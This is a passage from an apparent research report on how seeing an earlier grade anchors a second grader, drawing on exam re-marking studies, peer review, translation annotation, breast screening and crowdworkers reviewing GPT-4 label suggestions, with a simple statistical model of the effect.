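When the checker can see the earlier grade, the covariance between the two grades rises to 2*w* + (1 − *w*), which is 1 + *w*. The variance of the checker's grades becomes 2(1 − *w* + *w*²). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

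correlation = (1 + *w*) / [2√(1 − *w* + *w*²)].

| Weight on the earlier grade (*w*) | Correlation between the two grades | Average gap, compared with blind grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 20% |

No one's skill changes between the rows of this table, and the checker reads each answer just as carefully and makes just as many errors of their own. Most teams would worry about a correlation of 0.50 and be pleased with 0.87, but the correlation is higher only because the checker could see the first grade.

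The inflated figure also misleads when someone uses it in another formula. If a team puts 0.87 into the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the evaluator's and checker's grades appears to have a reliability of 0.93. In the model, its actual reliability is 0.62. Two blind graders would have done slightly better, at 0.67, because a checker who moves toward the evaluator's grade also picks up its error, and the average then counts that error more than once.

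The last column of the table gives a way to estimate *w* from real data. The gap between the sighted grade and the earlier one is always (1 − *w*) times the gap under blind grading, even if the checker is generally harsher than the evaluator. If the average gap is 2 marks when people grade blind and 1 mark when they can see the earlier grade, *w* is about 0.5.

Real checkers may not blend the earlier grade with their own. A checker who keeps half of the earlier grades and regrades the rest without seeing them would also halve the average gap, but the correlation in the model would be 0.75 instead of 0.87. So *w* is best understood as a summary of how much a group of checkers moved on average, and is weak evidence of what any of them did with a particular answer.

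### Exam scripts with and without the first marks

Exam boards have good data on this because they can photocopy a script, remove the marks and comments, and ask another examiner to mark it. In an early experiment by Roger Murphy (1979), summarised by the English exam board AQA, two senior examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts from the GCE, a school examination. The original marks and comments were still on 100 of the scripts, and Murphy had removed them from the other 100. According to AQA's summary, removing them considerably changed how closely the senior examiners' marks agreed with the original ones. Michelle Meadows says in *The Use of "Live" Versus Photocopied Scripts in the First Phase Sample* that the differences between the two sets of marks were about twice as large on the clean scripts, which implies a *w* of roughly 0.5.

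Murphy used different scripts for the sighted and blind conditions, which weakens the design. If the hundred clean scripts happened to be harder to mark, the gaps would have been larger anyway.

A later experiment avoided this problem. It used 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English from the June 2004 GCSE, the exam that most English pupils take at about 16. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each re-marked half of the scripts with the original marks and comments visible and the other half without them. The two examiners had opposite halves, so both conditions covered all 200 scripts. Two less senior assistant examiners also re-marked the scripts blind.

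| Compared with the original marks | Blind, assistants | Blind, seniors | Sighted, seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classical Greek (out of 60)** | | | |
| Exactly the same mark | 16% | 17% | 50% |
| Average gap in marks | 2.16 | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| **English (out of 40)** | | | |
| Exactly the same mark | 8% | 3% | 36% |
| Average gap in marks | 4.49 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
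| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The kappa here is weighted. On every measure, the senior examiners' marks were much closer to the original marks when they could see them. The Greek examiners were mostly looking for specified responses, while the English examiners had to judge the quality of the writing, and disagreement in blind marking was far greater in English. Even so, seeing the original marks shrank the seniors' average gap by about two-thirds in both subjects, giving a *w* of about 0.66 in Greek and 0.67 in English.

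The correlation hardly moved in Greek, because it was already 0.96 when the seniors marked blind. Someone who looked only at the Greek correlation would have concluded that the visible marks made little difference, even though the share of exact matches tripled. In English, the correlation rose from a level that would worry an exam board to one it would accept.

The blending model fits the Greek marks well. If the seniors had moved every mark two-thirds of the way towards the original and rounded the result, about 45% of their marks would have matched the original exactly, and 50% did. The model fits the English marks less well. The same calculation predicts about 15% exact matches, but the actual figure was 36%. The English examiners probably kept many of the original marks and changed others substantially. They might have skimmed some scripts, or read the comments and been persuaded.

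Visible marks also hid a difference in severity. The English seniors gave an average of 25.3 marks when they marked blind, about three more than the original average of 22.1, but only 22.7 when they could see the original marks. A team that monitored its graders only through sighted review would have thought that these examiners shared the original markers' standard. It would also have referred far fewer scripts for a further opinion. In the experiment, the principal examiner settled any difference of more than a tenth of the available marks. In English, this applied to 103 of the 200 scripts that the seniors marked blind, but only 23 of the 200 that they marked with the original marks visible. In Greek, it applied to five scripts marked blind and none marked with the original marks visible.

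Sighted marking did not save time. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not the scripts were annotated, though some had expected the annotated ones to go faster. This weakens the usual case for letting the second person see the first grade. The finding may not apply to AI outputs, because these examiners had to produce a full set of marks for every script, whereas checkers in the consulting project could confirm a grade by leaving a cell empty.

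Blind disagreement may have been somewhat larger in this experiment than in a real exam season, because the examiners reviewed the mark scheme together but didn't have the full training meeting that normally comes first. That wouldn't explain the difference between the two conditions, though, because the same seniors took part in both.

### When the second examiner is senior

*An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) used many more examiners and the same 100 scripts per subject in both conditions. In English, 16 assistants marked clean copies and 16 worked in pairs, where the second examiner could see the first one's marks and comments. Business Studies had the same design with one fewer of these pairs.

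In each subject, five of the eight pairs who marked blind had significantly different average marks. Only two of the eight sighted pairs did in English, and one of seven in Business Studies. Fearnley had tried to match severe examiners with lenient ones in the sighted pairs, which should have made their averages differ more.

Each subject also had two senior examiners. One marked clean scripts, while the other marked scripts that already carried two assistants' marks and comments. In English, the marks of the senior who saw the assistants' marks correlated with them at 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for the senior who marked clean scripts. In Business Studies, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.88 for the senior who saw the marks and 0.69 and 0.80 for the one who didn't.

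Each condition had only one senior, but Fearnley's full set of correlations makes it unlikely that the sighted seniors simply tended to agree with everyone. The two English seniors had almost the same average correlation, about 0.8, with the other assistants in the sighted group, whose marks neither senior had seen. In Business Studies, the sighted senior's average was slightly lower than the blind senior's. In both subjects, the sighted senior agreed unusually well only with the people whose marks they had seen.

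Those two English assistants were also the harshest of the 32, with averages of 32.4 and 32.5 out of 54. The senior who saw their marks averaged 33.6, while the senior who marked blind averaged 35.1. Fearnley suggests that the visible marks may have pulled the first senior's average down, although with only one senior in each condition, the difference could equally be one of temperament. The correlations, however, suggest that seniority offers little protection against anchoring, and exam boards rely on senior examiners to correct everyone else. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports that seniors normally re-marked samples of an examiner's work with the original marks visible.

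Meadows looked for the same effect in live exam marking from June 2002. Before an examiner could begin full marking, a senior examiner re-marked ten of their scripts. Five were photocopies that every examiner had marked and that had a pre-agreed mark. The other five came from the examiner's own allocation and showed the examiner's marks. The gaps between the two examiners' marks were larger on the photocopies than on the other scripts, by about 30% in science subjects and nearly 40% in arts subjects. In History they were about 80% larger, but in English Literature there was no difference.

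This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because the photocopies differed from the other scripts in more than one way. Examiners chose the other five scripts themselves, and the photocopies had marks fixed in advance, which left the senior less room to accept a reasonable alternative. Still, the evidence comes from ordinary working conditions, in which seniors were deciding whether to let an examiner continue. Seniors cleared only 43% of examiners at once, so they were not simply approving everything, but they still agreed more closely with marks they could see.

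None of these studies separates the effect of the mark from that of the comments. Murphy, Fearnley and the GCSE experiment either removed both or left both, so the number might have influenced the second marker most, or the underlining and marginal notes might have. This matters for AI outputs because a team could easily show a checker the evaluator's reasons while hiding the grade, and we can't tell from these experiments how much of the pull would remain.

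### A trial that found no anchoring

The best-designed contrary evidence comes from peer review of scientific papers. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers may then revise their scores. Most don't, and authors often complain that reviewers are stuck on their first impressions. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial to test this complaint.

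They recruited 108 researchers, mostly PhD students, and asked each of them to review the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products. The control group saw the main result as an animated chart, in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw only the first frame, in which the rating rose to just 2.23. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. Blaming the website gave reviewers no reason to punish the paper's authors. Participants believed the study was about animated figures, and none had to be excluded for guessing its real purpose.

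If reviewers anchor on their own first scores, their revised scores should stay below the control group's, but they ended up close to them. Reviewers who saw the frozen chart initially gave the paper an average overall score of 5.52 out of 10, then raised it to 5.91, slightly below the control group's 6.04. Their average score for the quality of the evidence, on a separate four-point scale, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, slightly above the control group's 2.35. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

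The trial also shows why a low rate of changes is poor evidence of anchoring. Of the 54 reviewers who saw the corrected chart, 39 kept their overall score, and 28 of those changed no score at all. Yet the revised average was close to the average from fresh reviewers, presumably because many reviewers didn't think the better result deserved a higher score. Without the fresh reviewers as a control group, the unchanged scores would have looked like stubbornness. Similarly, a checker who confirms 90% of grades isn't necessarily anchored.

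However, the result is less conclusive than it sounds. Liu and colleagues summarise each comparison as the chance that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.50 means no difference. For the overall score, the value was 0.59 before the correction and 0.50 after it, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.40 to 0.61. That range includes 0.59, so it is possible that reviewers didn't adjust their overall scores at all. The evidence scores are more informative because their value fell from 0.64 to 0.49, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.59. A complete failure to adjust is therefore unlikely, but a modest pull is still possible.

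The intervals are so wide because scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected when they chose the sample size. They also report a hint that confidence matters. Reasonably confident reviewers had exactly the same average score as confident reviewers in the control group, while unconfident reviewers averaged about half a point lower than unconfident controls. Each group had only 13 unconfident reviewers, so this difference is at most a reason to run another study.

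Even a precise null result would have been weak evidence about checkers, because their setting differs from the trial's. The anchor in the trial was the reviewer's own score, not a colleague's. Reviewers had already formed an opinion by reading the paper, whereas a checker in sighted review may see the grade before reading the answer. Something objective had also changed between the reviewers' two scores, and the experimenter pointed it out, whereas a checker usually works from the same answer the evaluator saw. Reviewers also worked privately, with no colleague to contradict. The trial is more relevant to people who reconsider their own grades, such as the clinician who reviewed criteria again after language models had disagreed.

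Liu and colleagues also cite two peer-review experiments that are closer to layered grading. In one, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing made-up scores presented as those of other reviewers. The other, a large randomised trial at a machine-learning conference, found no evidence of herding, the tendency of reviewers to follow one another's opinions, in their discussions. In both experiments, reviewers had first formed their own view. The exam results, which show much larger effects, come from people who saw the earlier mark and the script together. That difference in timing may explain part of the contrast, but no study here varied only the timing.

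### Influence and harm

The exam experiments leave little doubt that a visible mark changes the next one. They don't show that the change is for the worse, because they measure how close the second mark came to the first, which was not necessarily right. When the English seniors could see the original marks, their average fell by more than two and a half marks. The agreement figures would be the same whether the seniors had adopted excessive harshness that they should have corrected or had been kept from marking too generously themselves.

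Much of the agreement could also have an innocent explanation. An examiner who reads a comment in the margin may notice a good point they would have missed, and give the same mark for the same good reason. In the blending model, a checker with *w* at 0.5 in effect averages two opinions, and if both graders are equally skilled, that average may well be more accurate than either alone. The pull could therefore improve the final grade, but it would also make the agreement statistics worthless as evidence of that improvement.

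Researchers need a standard independent of the experiment's graders to tell good influence from bad, and exam marking rarely has one. Fearnley tried six versions of the "true" mark, based on the two senior examiners and on averages of the assistants. The versions differed significantly in both English and Business Studies. The two seniors' marks correlated at only 0.86 in English and 0.77 in Business Studies. Grades of AI outputs are sometimes easier to settle. For example, anyone can look up whether a cited study exists.

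Suppose two answers each deserve a 4. The evaluator misses the first answer's main strength and gives it a 2. The checker would have given it a 4, but sees the 2 and settles on 3. The evaluator correctly gives the second answer a 4, and the checker, who would have given it a 2, also settles on 3. Both checkers moved one point towards the grade they saw, which made the first checker's grade one point less accurate and the second's one point more accurate.

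## Whether seeing the earlier grade makes the final grade more accurate

If the two checkers in the last example had worked blind, one would have given the right grade and the other would have been two points out. When they saw the earlier grades, each was one point out. The average error is one point in both cases, but sighted review avoided the two-point error. Variance reflects this because it squares each error, and the average squared error falls from 2 to 1. A team that grades medical advice might accept more small errors in exchange for fewer large ones.

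### When anchoring works like averaging

The same thing happens over many answers if the two graders' errors are unrelated. In the blending model, a checker's sighted grade takes a share *w* of the evaluator's error and a share 1 − *w* of the checker's own. If each person's errors have a variance of 1, the error variance of the sighted grade is

*w*² + (1 − *w*)².

This equals 1 if the checker ignores the earlier grade or copies it, and is lower for every weight in between. The minimum is 0.5, at *w* = 0.5, which is also the error variance of the average of two blind grades.

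In this model, sighted review is therefore more accurate than a single blind regrade, but at best only as accurate as the average of two blind grades. Averaging the evaluator's grade with the checker's sighted grade gives an error variance of (1 + *w*²)/2, which is 0.625 at *w* = 0.5, compared with 0.5 for two averaged blind grades.

An evaluator who is consistently harsh or lenient changes the result. Suppose the evaluator's grades are off by *b* on average, measured in standard deviations of random error, and the checker's blind grades have no such slant. The sighted grade inherits *w* × *b* of it, so its mean squared error is

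*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + *w*²*b*².

At *w* = 0.5 this is 0.5 + *b*²/4, which is worse than the blind grade's 1 when *b* is above about 1.4. If the evaluator and the checker both varied as much as Ana in the earlier example, and the evaluator were as harsh as Ben, *b* would be right at that limit.

| Weight on the earlier grade (*w*) | Error of sighted grade, no slant | Error of sighted grade, *b* = 1 | Error of sighted grade, *b* = 2 | Error of the pair's average, no slant |
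|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 3.24 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

In general, sighted review is better when *w* is below 2/(2 + *b*²). With a weight of about two-thirds, as in the GCSE experiment, a slant of one standard deviation is enough to cancel the benefit.

A strong pull also does more harm when the checker is the better grader. If the checker's random errors are half the size of the evaluator's, the ideal weight on the evaluator's grade is 0.2, and any weight above 0.4 makes the sighted grade less accurate than the checker's blind one. This is probably common, because review chains usually put the more experienced person later.

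In the model, the checker reads the answer equally carefully whether or not they see the earlier grade, and the evaluator gives them only a number. Real checkers may skim because someone has already graded the answer, or may notice a fabricated citation because the evaluator flagged it. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### One blind mark, two blind marks or a review

The most direct test comes from school exams. Ofqual, the English exam regulator, compared four ways of handling a challenged mark in *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015). The study used 280 scripts from three exam units, each run by a different exam board. All of the scripts had gone through an official review in 2014, and the 32 examiners were senior and had carried out such reviews.

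In the first procedure, the standard one, an examiner saw the original marks and comments and was supposed to change a mark only if it could not be justified. The second was the same, except that the researchers discarded any change to the script's total that fell within a set tolerance. In the third, one examiner marked a clean copy. In the fourth, two examiners marked clean copies separately and then settled their differences by phone.

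Every procedure produced marks closer to the estimated true score than the original marks. Two blind marks with a discussion came closest, matching the estimated true score exactly on 28% of scripts and coming within two marks on 86%, compared with 18% and 74% for the original marks. Sighted review was second, about five or six percentage points behind. A single blind re-mark was slightly less accurate than sighted review overall, and it was the worst procedure in unit C, which had a few long questions.

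The model predicts this order. In unit A, changes from the original mark had a standard deviation of 2.66 under sighted review and 3.59 under single blind marking. In unit C, the figures were 2.62 and 3.90. These ratios imply a *w* of roughly 0.26 in unit A and 0.33 in unit C, at most about half the pull in the GCSE experiment. With such weights, sighted review has an error variance of about 0.6 in the model, compared with 1 for one blind mark and 0.5 for the average of two.

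Ofqual's method of estimating the true score complicates the result. It averaged all the single blind marks for each script, which would be eight to twelve marks if the scripts were spread evenly among the examiners. Each blind mark was therefore compared with an average that included it. The phone discussions also started from these blind marks, whereas the sighted marks were not included in the average.

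This flaw could explain all of the double-blind procedure's small lead. Suppose each script has eight blind marks with unrelated errors. A sighted mark with *w* at 0.5 and the average of two blind marks would be equally accurate, but their mean squared distances from the estimated true score would be 0.625 and 0.375 respectively. The flaw also favoured the single blind re-mark, but sighted review still did better, so that result is more trustworthy than the double-blind procedure's lead.

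Ofqual suggests that a new examiner introduces new mistakes, which may outweigh the benefit of independence. The examiners' accounts fit this. When asked why two blind marks differed, they often said one of the markers had missed something that deserved credit. One examiner who preferred the standard review said seeing the original marks reassured them that nothing had been missed. None of the 31 examiners who answered the questionnaire chose the single blind re-mark as the best process.

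Other details show that a visible mark does more than anchor reviewers. One script in unit B gained up to 44 marks under sighted review and 45 under blind marking, so anchoring didn't stop reviewers from finding a large error. In unit C, sighted reviewers raised marks by 0.85 on average, while blind examiners raised them by only 0.01. If seeing the original mark had only held reviewers back, they would have changed marks less than the blind examiners did. Perhaps seeing where the first examiner gave credit made it easier to notice where credit was missing.

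The examiners also interpreted "sighted review" differently. Of the 31 examiners, 28 said that in live reviews they left a mark alone if it could be justified. Yet 12 also said they basically re-marked everything, while another 12 said they didn't. The result might have been different if every examiner in the experiment had looked only for unjustifiable marks.

### What averaging adds

Fearnley tested the model's other prediction, that averaging helps less when the second examiner has seen the first mark, by comparing marks with those a senior examiner gave to clean scripts. In English, which was marked out of 54, single blind marks differed from the senior examiner's by 3.9 on average, and the averages of randomly chosen blind pairs differed by 3.1. When second examiners had seen the first mark, their own marks differed by 3.8, and the average of the two marks differed by 3.4.

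Averaging therefore gained 0.8 of a mark for blind pairs and 0.4 for sighted pairs. Part of this difference arises because Fearnley deliberately combined severe and lenient examiners in the sighted pairs. Blind pairs chosen by similar rules gained 0.6, only slightly more than the sighted pairs.

The contrast looks stronger in Business Studies, where averaging two marks reduced the blind group's distance from the senior examiner's marks from 5.2 to 4.5 but left the sighted group's at 6.3. Fearnley suggests that the visible marks were responsible, but a difference in severity explains the contrast at least as well. The sighted group gave 28.2 marks on average and the senior examiner gave 22.8, so most of the 6.3 came from generosity, which remains when two generous marks are averaged. The blind group averaged 25.6, so it was less generous and had more random error for averaging to remove.

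The model also predicts that the second examiner's own mark should be more accurate when the first examiner's mark is visible. In English it was barely more accurate, differing from the senior examiner's mark by 3.8 when the first mark was visible and 3.9 when it was not. This is only weak evidence against the model, because different examiners worked in the two groups and one senior examiner's marks are an imperfect standard.

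When questions have known answers, researchers don't have to choose a standard for accuracy. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had non-experts answer questions and then revise either their own answers or someone else's. One task was to guess a film review's score out of ten, and another was multiple-choice maths. Revision reduced the average squared error on the film scores from 2.43 to 2.00 and raised maths accuracy from 83% to 88%.

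That shows a second look helped, but not that it was the best use of a second person. The researchers aimed for five people per question, and a majority vote on their blind answers, before any revision, was more accurate than one revised answer, with a squared error of 1.75 and an accuracy of 90%. A vote on the revised answers did better still, with a squared error of 1.51 and an accuracy of 98%, though it took two rounds of work. The blending model doesn't predict this last gain because it doesn't allow for a second look that uncovers something new.

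### Errors and differences of opinion

Ofqual tested rules that discard a reviewer's small changes to a mark, on the reasoning that two experts can reasonably differ by a mark or two and such a change may only replace one acceptable opinion with another. It tried tolerances of two and three marks. Both made the results less accurate than the same kind of review without a tolerance, and the three-mark tolerance reduced accuracy more. In unit A, the three-mark tolerance left 87% of scripts with their original mark, whereas reviewers had left only 20% unchanged. The discarded changes must, on balance, have been improvements.

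This is relevant to the consulting project, which told its checkers to leave defensible grades alone. Reviewers in the standard exam review had similar instructions, but in unit A they still changed the total on about three-quarters of the scripts. Sighted review did well in that experiment with reviewers who changed marks freely. A checker who follows the "defensible" rule strictly may lose some of that accuracy, although a rule that relies on judgement is less crude than a numerical cut-off.

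In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues had seven groups of examiners in biology and English language each mark 50 scripts blind and review 50 that showed the original marks. Reviewed marks varied less than blind ones, and on some answers the blind marks were consistently higher or lower than the reviewed ones. The researchers describe the original mark as an anchor. But they had also told reviewers to change only errors, so some of the extra agreement came from following that instruction. The study had no true scores, so it can't show which marks were more accurate.

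Its main contribution is a breakdown of 120 answers on which examiners had disagreed. Some disagreements came from mistakes. In one biology answer, a pupil wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", although it is the blood vessels that constrict, and an examiner who was scanning for the keyword gave the mark. Lapses of attention contributed to disagreement on 23 of the 64 biology answers but only 2 of the 56 English answers. In English, the usual cause was a mark scheme too imprecise to settle the mark, which contributed to disagreement on 48 answers.

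A second reading can make the final mark more accurate by correcting a lapse of attention. If the mark scheme allows either of two marks, being swayed from one to the other changes accuracy little. The large rise in agreement that visible marks produced in English may therefore be weaker evidence of a change in accuracy, for better or worse, than a smaller rise in biology would be. Similarly, graders of AI outputs can more easily defend two different grades for tone than for whether a dose is correct.

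### A second pass over machine translations

The closest evidence on AI outputs comes from a Google study, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators graded translations of news articles from Chinese to English or from English to German. Nearly all of the translations were by machines. The translators highlighted each error and labelled its type and severity, and a formula then turned the highlighted errors into a score.

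Three translators first marked each document from scratch. One of them then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. In a separate condition, translators revised marks from an automatic system based on GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now far behind current models. The researchers didn't tell the translators where the earlier marks came from.

| Per 100 earlier marks | Own marks | A colleague's marks | Automatic marks |
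|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Kept | 81 | 62 | 48 |
| Changed | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| Deleted | 11 | 25 | 29 |
| New marks added | 30 | 59 | 174 |
| **English to German** | | | |
| Kept | 83 | 67 | 48 |
| Changed | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| Deleted | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| New marks added | 41 | 55 | 202 |

These translators did not simply accept the earlier marks. They deleted a fifth to a quarter of a colleague's marks and added more than twice as many as they deleted, which left about a third more marks than before. Even people who revised their own work added at least 30 marks for every 100 they had already made. Riley and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a second pass is finding errors that the first one missed. The translators added so many marks to the automatic ones partly because human translators working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic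 systems.

To find out whether the revised marks were better, the researchers compared the translator who revised their own marks with one of the two who had swapped. Neither had seen the other's work. Between the first and second passes, the overlap in the characters they highlighted, scored from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese to English and from 0.34 to 0.39 for English to German. Agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they tied, rose from 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese to English and from 0.57 to 0.65 for English to German.

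Agreement between two checkers who each saw a different evaluator's grade is much better evidence of accuracy than agreement between a checker and the evaluator whose grade the checker saw. Neither checker could influence the other, so seeing an earlier grade could not directly raise their agreement. In the blending model, two blind graders correlate at 0.50, while two such checkers with *w* at 0.5 correlate at 0.67, because each checker's grade contains less random error.

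Still, the higher agreement doesn't prove higher quality, because the second pass added so many marks that some of the rise in overlap would have happened even if the new marks were worthless. Two people who each highlight a random 10% of the characters would have an overlap score of 0.10, and at 13% the score would be 0.13. Extra marks don't inflate the ranking measure in such an obvious way, so its rise is more convincing.

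Both measures would also rise if a second pass made translators more consistent in applying the same mistaken habit, such as marking unusual but correct phrases as errors. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show that under some conditions no number of repeated checks can distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that a shared bias supports. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on agreement because they had no independent standard.

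The answer also depends on what the revised labels are compared with. Earlier research had found that people who corrected a program's grammatical labels agreed with each other more, and did better work, than people who labelled text from scratch. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) changed how quality was judged and gave the from-scratch labels a round of human review too. In that experiment, the labels that had started with a program were worse. Like the earlier research, the Google study compares two passes with one, so it doesn't show whether letting a colleague see and revise the first person's marks is better than combining the marks of two people who both worked from scratch.

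### False marks planted in the queue

The same researchers also tested whether translators would accept wrong marks. In one document per language pair, they highlighted one or two random words in each segment, where none of the three human graders had seen a problem, and labelled them as major errors. They mixed these with the real marks of the translator who had marked the most errors, so that the false ones would stand out less.

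| Planted false marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 12.8% | 4.9% | 82.3% |
| English to German | 24.8% | 4.4% | 70.8% |

Riley and colleagues had expected translators to keep almost none of the false marks. Individual translators varied widely around the averages. The median translator kept 8.8% for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, but one English-to-German translator kept 78.8%. No single weight *w* describes a group in which most people examine the earlier marks and one accepts most of them.

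The translators could generally tell good marks from bad. They kept more than 60% of a colleague's genuine marks and far fewer of the planted ones, though the two kinds were on different documents. A few planted marks may have fallen on real errors that all three graders had missed, and keeping those would be reasonable. But a random word with a random label is probably easier to reject than a colleague's plausible mistake, so these rates may overstate how well reviewers catch real grading mistakes. The test also covers only false marks, so it doesn't measure how often both passes missed an error. Those misses matter more if the main purpose of a second pass is to find what the first one overlooked.

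### When a visible decision hides a disagreement

Unlike the grading of exams and translations, breast screening can be checked against an outcome, because biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show who had cancer. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group makes the decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared about 380,000 women whose second reader could not see the first decision on screen with about 740,000 whose second reader could.

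Among women at their first screening, when the first reader chose recall, the second reader did too in 74.7% of cases if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no need for recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% either way. Seeing the first decision made a difference only when that decision was recall, plausibly because readers hesitate to dismiss a colleague's suspicion of cancer, while "nothing found" is so common that it carries little information.

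| After any third opinion | Second reader blind | Second reader sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found, out of those found at screening or within three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Blind reading led to about two fewer recalls per thousand women and found about the same share of cancers. Cooper and colleagues' explanation is that when a second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, there is no disagreement to send the case for a third opinion. In the GCSE experiment too, far fewer English scripts went to the principal examiner when the original marks were visible.

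This was not a randomised experiment, and there is a clear sign that the centres differed in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%). They might have acted differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the centres with blind reading may have had more experienced staff or different patients. Recalls were also lower with blind reading within the six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole gap.

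A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe had a different result because the programme recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. Blind reading found 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% for sighted reading, but it also raised unnecessary recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. Hiding the first decision exposed more disagreements in both countries. In the Netherlands these led to extra recalls, some of which found cancer, while in England a third opinion determined which ones led to a recall.

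A team that grades chatbot answers has an equivalent choice when two blind graders disagree. It can fail the answer automatically or send it to someone else. Failing it automatically would catch more dangerous answers but also reject more good ones. If the second grader can see the first grade, some of these disagreements never appear, so neither rule is applied to those answers.

In a smaller Scottish study, pairs of readers who agreed more did not find more or fewer cancers. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations by 81 pairs, whose kappas ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. The second reader began blind but could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Some pairs had read only a hundred or so examinations, and the data left out cancers that appeared between screenings, so the study could have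 missed a modest relationship. The only clear effect was that pairs who agreed less sent more cases to the third reader, which added to the workload.

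## Review of grades first proposed by an AI model

In most of the experiments so far, a person gave the first grade. Many teams now have a language model propose it and ask people to confirm or change it. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool in which a model rates clinical trials for risk of bias and experts can change any part of its output. In *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model scores recordings and written work from medical training, and each score stays provisional until a person accepts or overrides it. A medical centre in Dallas has used the system on more than 7,000 performances since 2023. Neither tool grades AI outputs, but a team with an LLM judge can use the same arrangement for chatbot answers.

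A model differs from a human evaluator in two relevant ways. First, one model usually grades the whole queue, so every reviewer sees the same errors. Second, teams often use the reviewed grades to measure the model's quality, which is risky if the model influenced those grades. Counting the changes reviewers make doesn't show how much the model influenced the reviewers. The ROBoto2 data make it possible to count the experts' changes, but the paper acknowledges that seeing the model's output may have affected the experts' answers.

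### Suggestions shown to 410 annotators

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this influence with 410 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They labelled human speech, not AI outputs. In the main experiment, they read 200 quotes from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal, applied to each. Five people labelled each quote.

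A control group labeled quotes without seeing GPT-4's labels, while three other groups saw them. The first group saw the labels listed as suggestions under the quote, the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the participants had also chosen.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Blind | With GPT-4's suggestions |
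|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. They are narrow compared with the gap between blind and assisted labelling, so saying that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the labels in advance produced unanimous agreement most often.

Annotators took longer when they saw GPT-4's suggested labels, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds for the control group, which worked without them. The assisted annotators also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the control group, so they were probably not clicking through without reading.

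The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded from the quotes. Without GPT-4's tags, a majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes. With the tags in view, a majority applied it to 19, which moved it from one of the rarest reasons for a decision about vaccination to one of the more common ones.

### Scoring a model against people it influenced

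Schroeder and colleagues then did what many teams do with reviewed labels, and used them to score the model. They used the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also gave, and recall is the share of the people's labels that the model also gave. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × (quotes that both labelled) / (quotes the model labelled + quotes the people labelled).

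F1 is 1 when the two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the blind majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that the researchers tested in the same way, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The researchers scored the same model labels each time, so neither model had improved.

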